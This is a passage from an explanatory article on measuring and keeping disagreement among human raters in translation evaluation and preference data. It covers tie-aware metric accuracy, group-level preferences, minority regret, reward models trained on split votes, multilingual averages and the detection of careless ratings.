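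Deutsch and colleagues propose a simpler measure:

accuracy = (pairs in the right order + pairs tied by both people and metric) / all pairs

This would be unfair to metrics that never give equal scores, so they treat two metric scores as tied if the difference is below a threshold, and choose the threshold that maximises the metric's accuracy. Proietti and colleagues suspect that this adjustment favours metrics with continuous scores over human raters, who use only a few values.

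An evaluation that offers "no preference" as an answer can show whether speakers are indifferent or divided, which equal scores hide.

| 100 speakers | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| indifferent | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| divided | 48 | 48 | 4 |

In the first case a publisher can use either translation. In the second, whichever one the publisher uses will disappoint almost half the readers.

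### Two systems that tie but please different groups

If speakers are divided, the next step is to check whether votes differ between recognisable groups. For example, 100 readers, 60 from Brazil and 40 from Portugal, might compare two English–Portuguese systems.

| | Prefer system X | Prefer system Y |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil (60) | 42 (70%) | 18 (30%) |
| Portugal (40) | 8 (20%) | 32 (80%) |
| all readers (100) | 50 | 50 |

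The systems tie overall, but the groups clearly disagree. Even with only 40 readers from Portugal, the 95% interval for the share of them who prefer X runs from about 8% to 32%. Using either system for everybody gives 50 readers the version they prefer, while using X in Brazil and Y in Portugal raises that to 74.

The tie also depends on whom the evaluator recruited. With 40 Brazilians and 60 Portuguese who had the same tastes, Y would win by 60 to 40. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends recruiting raters by quota and recording their backgrounds, so that an evaluator can weight the answers to match the readership. If a product has far more users in Brazil, though, weighting would make X the clear winner and hide the objections from Portugal. Reporting the results for each country separately keeps those objections visible.

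If the publisher can afford only one version, the group results can still break the tie. The same paper discusses "minority regret", the loss to a smaller group compared with the best option for that group. Choosing X would satisfy 20% of Portuguese readers when 80% was possible, a loss of 60 percentage points. Choosing Y would mean a loss of 40 points for Brazilian readers. A publisher who wanted to limit the worst loss to either group would choose Y.

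Evaluators should choose the groups before they see the results. Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Déjà Vu* that running more statistical tests produces more false positives. If an evaluator compares two equally popular systems in 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold, one group will on average show a significant preference by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests corrects for this, but each group then needs more raters.

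### Accepting more than one translation

For many purposes a translation only has to be good enough. An evaluator could accept every translation in which, for example, no more than 10% of speakers see a serious error, and score a system by the share of its translations that pass. "There is nothing we can do about it", "It can't be helped" and "Nothing to be done" would probably all pass, and "Never mind" would fail. A system would no longer lose points for writing the less popular of two good translations.

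The threshold is meaningful only with enough raters. If 30% of speakers consider a translation seriously wrong, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that nobody on a panel of five will object. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure differences among translations that pass, so two systems could both score 95% even if most readers preferred one of them. An evaluator can measure preference separately, using only translations that have passed, so that a popular but wrong translation doesn't win.

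### Testing a metric against several raters

If researchers compare a metric with only one group of raters, they can't tell whether it agrees with speakers in general or only with that group. Suppose a metric matches three raters on 62%, 54% and 53% of pairs, while the raters match each other on 56%. If researchers used only the first rater, the metric would seem to match people six points more often than people match each other. Its average across all three raters is 56%, the same as the raters' agreement with each other.

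Some of the necessary data already exist. DiIanni and Deutsch mention that WMT's 2023 data include two extra rounds of human annotation. Proietti and colleagues repeated their comparison using different human groups as the standard, and their conclusions held.

Human scores can also correct a biased metric. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) combines a small set of human scores with a much larger set of metric scores. Suppose a metric puts system A four points ahead of system B on 2,000 unrated segments. On another 200 segments, the metric puts A five points ahead, but raters put it only one point ahead. The metric therefore exaggerates A's lead by four points on the rated segments. Subtracting that from the four-point lead on the unrated segments gives a corrected estimate of zero.

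The full method also gives the metric's scores less weight if they track human scores poorly. With enough unrated segments, it reduces the number of human ratings needed by roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric score differences. The reduction is about 36% for a correlation of 0.6 and about 9% for a correlation of −0.3, so even a metric that tends to give higher scores to translations people like less can be of some use.

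This removes the metric's bias relative to the raters, but the result is still the raters' average. In the Portuguese example, it would still show a tie. It could be more useful when applied to each group separately, because small groups have the fewest human ratings.

### Preference data for training

Developers also use divided votes to train language models. People compare two answers to a request, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, major public preference datasets contain either one annotator's opinion or a single label that combines several. The HelpSteer2 dataset originally included only the average of five ratings, but its developers later released the individual ratings.

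A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference *d* between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

probability = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>)

If the training data keep a 60:40 split, the best value of *d* is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and for a 95:5 split it is 2.94. If the data contain only the majority label, both cases look unanimous and training keeps pushing *d* upwards. The model then learns to assign the same confidence to a matter of taste as to a clear error. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by training on the share of designers who chose each image.

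Keeping the shares in the reward model doesn't by itself make the output more varied. A language model that always picks the highest-scoring answer will write "There is nothing we can do about it" every time. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* suggests measuring how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches that of human answers. This can be a poor goal for translation. A system that randomly wrote the first version for 60% of users and "It can't be helped" for 40% would match the human distribution. But it would give users the version they prefer only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always wrote the more popular one. Varying the output helps only if the system has some information about the reader.

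### Averages across languages

Multilingual evaluations can hide differences between languages in the same way. Kreutzer and colleagues compared two small language models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. Aya's win rate was 0.49 higher than Qwen's on average, but the difference ranged from −0.21 in English, where Qwen won more often, to 0.93 in Hebrew. A few prompts were enough to show a significant difference in Hebrew, but 300 were not enough in Chinese.

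They recommend reporting results by groups of languages, as translation researchers often do. On a leaderboard for European languages, Mixtral-8x7B ranked second of five models both overall and for languages with more than 50 million speakers, but fourth for those with fewer than 10 million.

Translating the test questions can also shift the results. Kreutzer and colleagues took prompts written by people in five languages and machine-translated them into another language and back. Aya's lead over another model, Gemma 2 9B, grew by 0.02 to 0.14 on average, depending on the translation system. They suggest that Aya performs better on translated prompts because its training included more of them. They therefore recommend using prompts originally written in the target language.

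Translation research also shows that a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. If 51% of 10,000 readers prefer one system, the lead is significant at about the 5% level, but 49% still prefer the other. We can't use these lessons to estimate how much native speakers of one language, such as Hebrew, disagree, because the comparison of Aya and Qwen used five runs of a single LLM judge, GPT-4o, rather than several native speakers.

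### Careless ratings

A serious objection to keeping every vote is that some votes are careless. If 10% of raters click at random, a translation that all the other raters prefer will get only 95% of the votes, and a true 80:20 split will look like 77:23. Careless votes pull results towards an even split, so an evaluator who keeps them all may mistake carelessness for a difference of taste.

But not all disagreement is random. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who had decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. The researchers reduced the influence of the sentences, then trained a program to recognise the annotators. It identified the right person 57.3% of the time when given a single answer and explanation, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right 96.4% of the time when given the average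 of 50 such pairs.

This shows that people have stable habits that are hard to see in a single judgment. But the program could also use writing style, such as one annotator's longer explanations, so the result doesn't prove that the annotators' opinions were equally stable. A careless rater can also be consistent, for example by always choosing the translation on the left.

An evaluator therefore needs a way to detect careless voting that doesn't depend on whether voters agree with the majority. The evaluator can include an obvious mistranslation in some pairs and show other pairs again later with the two versions swapped. If these checks show how many votes are random, the evaluator can correct the shares. For example, if 10% of votes are random and split evenly between the two versions, an observed share of 0.77 corrects to (0.77 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.80.

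Zhu and colleagues identified the designer in each panel who agreed least with the others. They suggest giving such designers less weight or asking for a second round of ratings instead of excluding them. A second round could reveal carelessness, but giving people less weight because they disagree would reduce the influence of a real minority view as well as that of errors. A rater who accepts "Never mind" as a translation of "Da kann man nichts machen" has probably not read the German, but one who prefers "It can't be helped" may have read it as carefully as the other raters.
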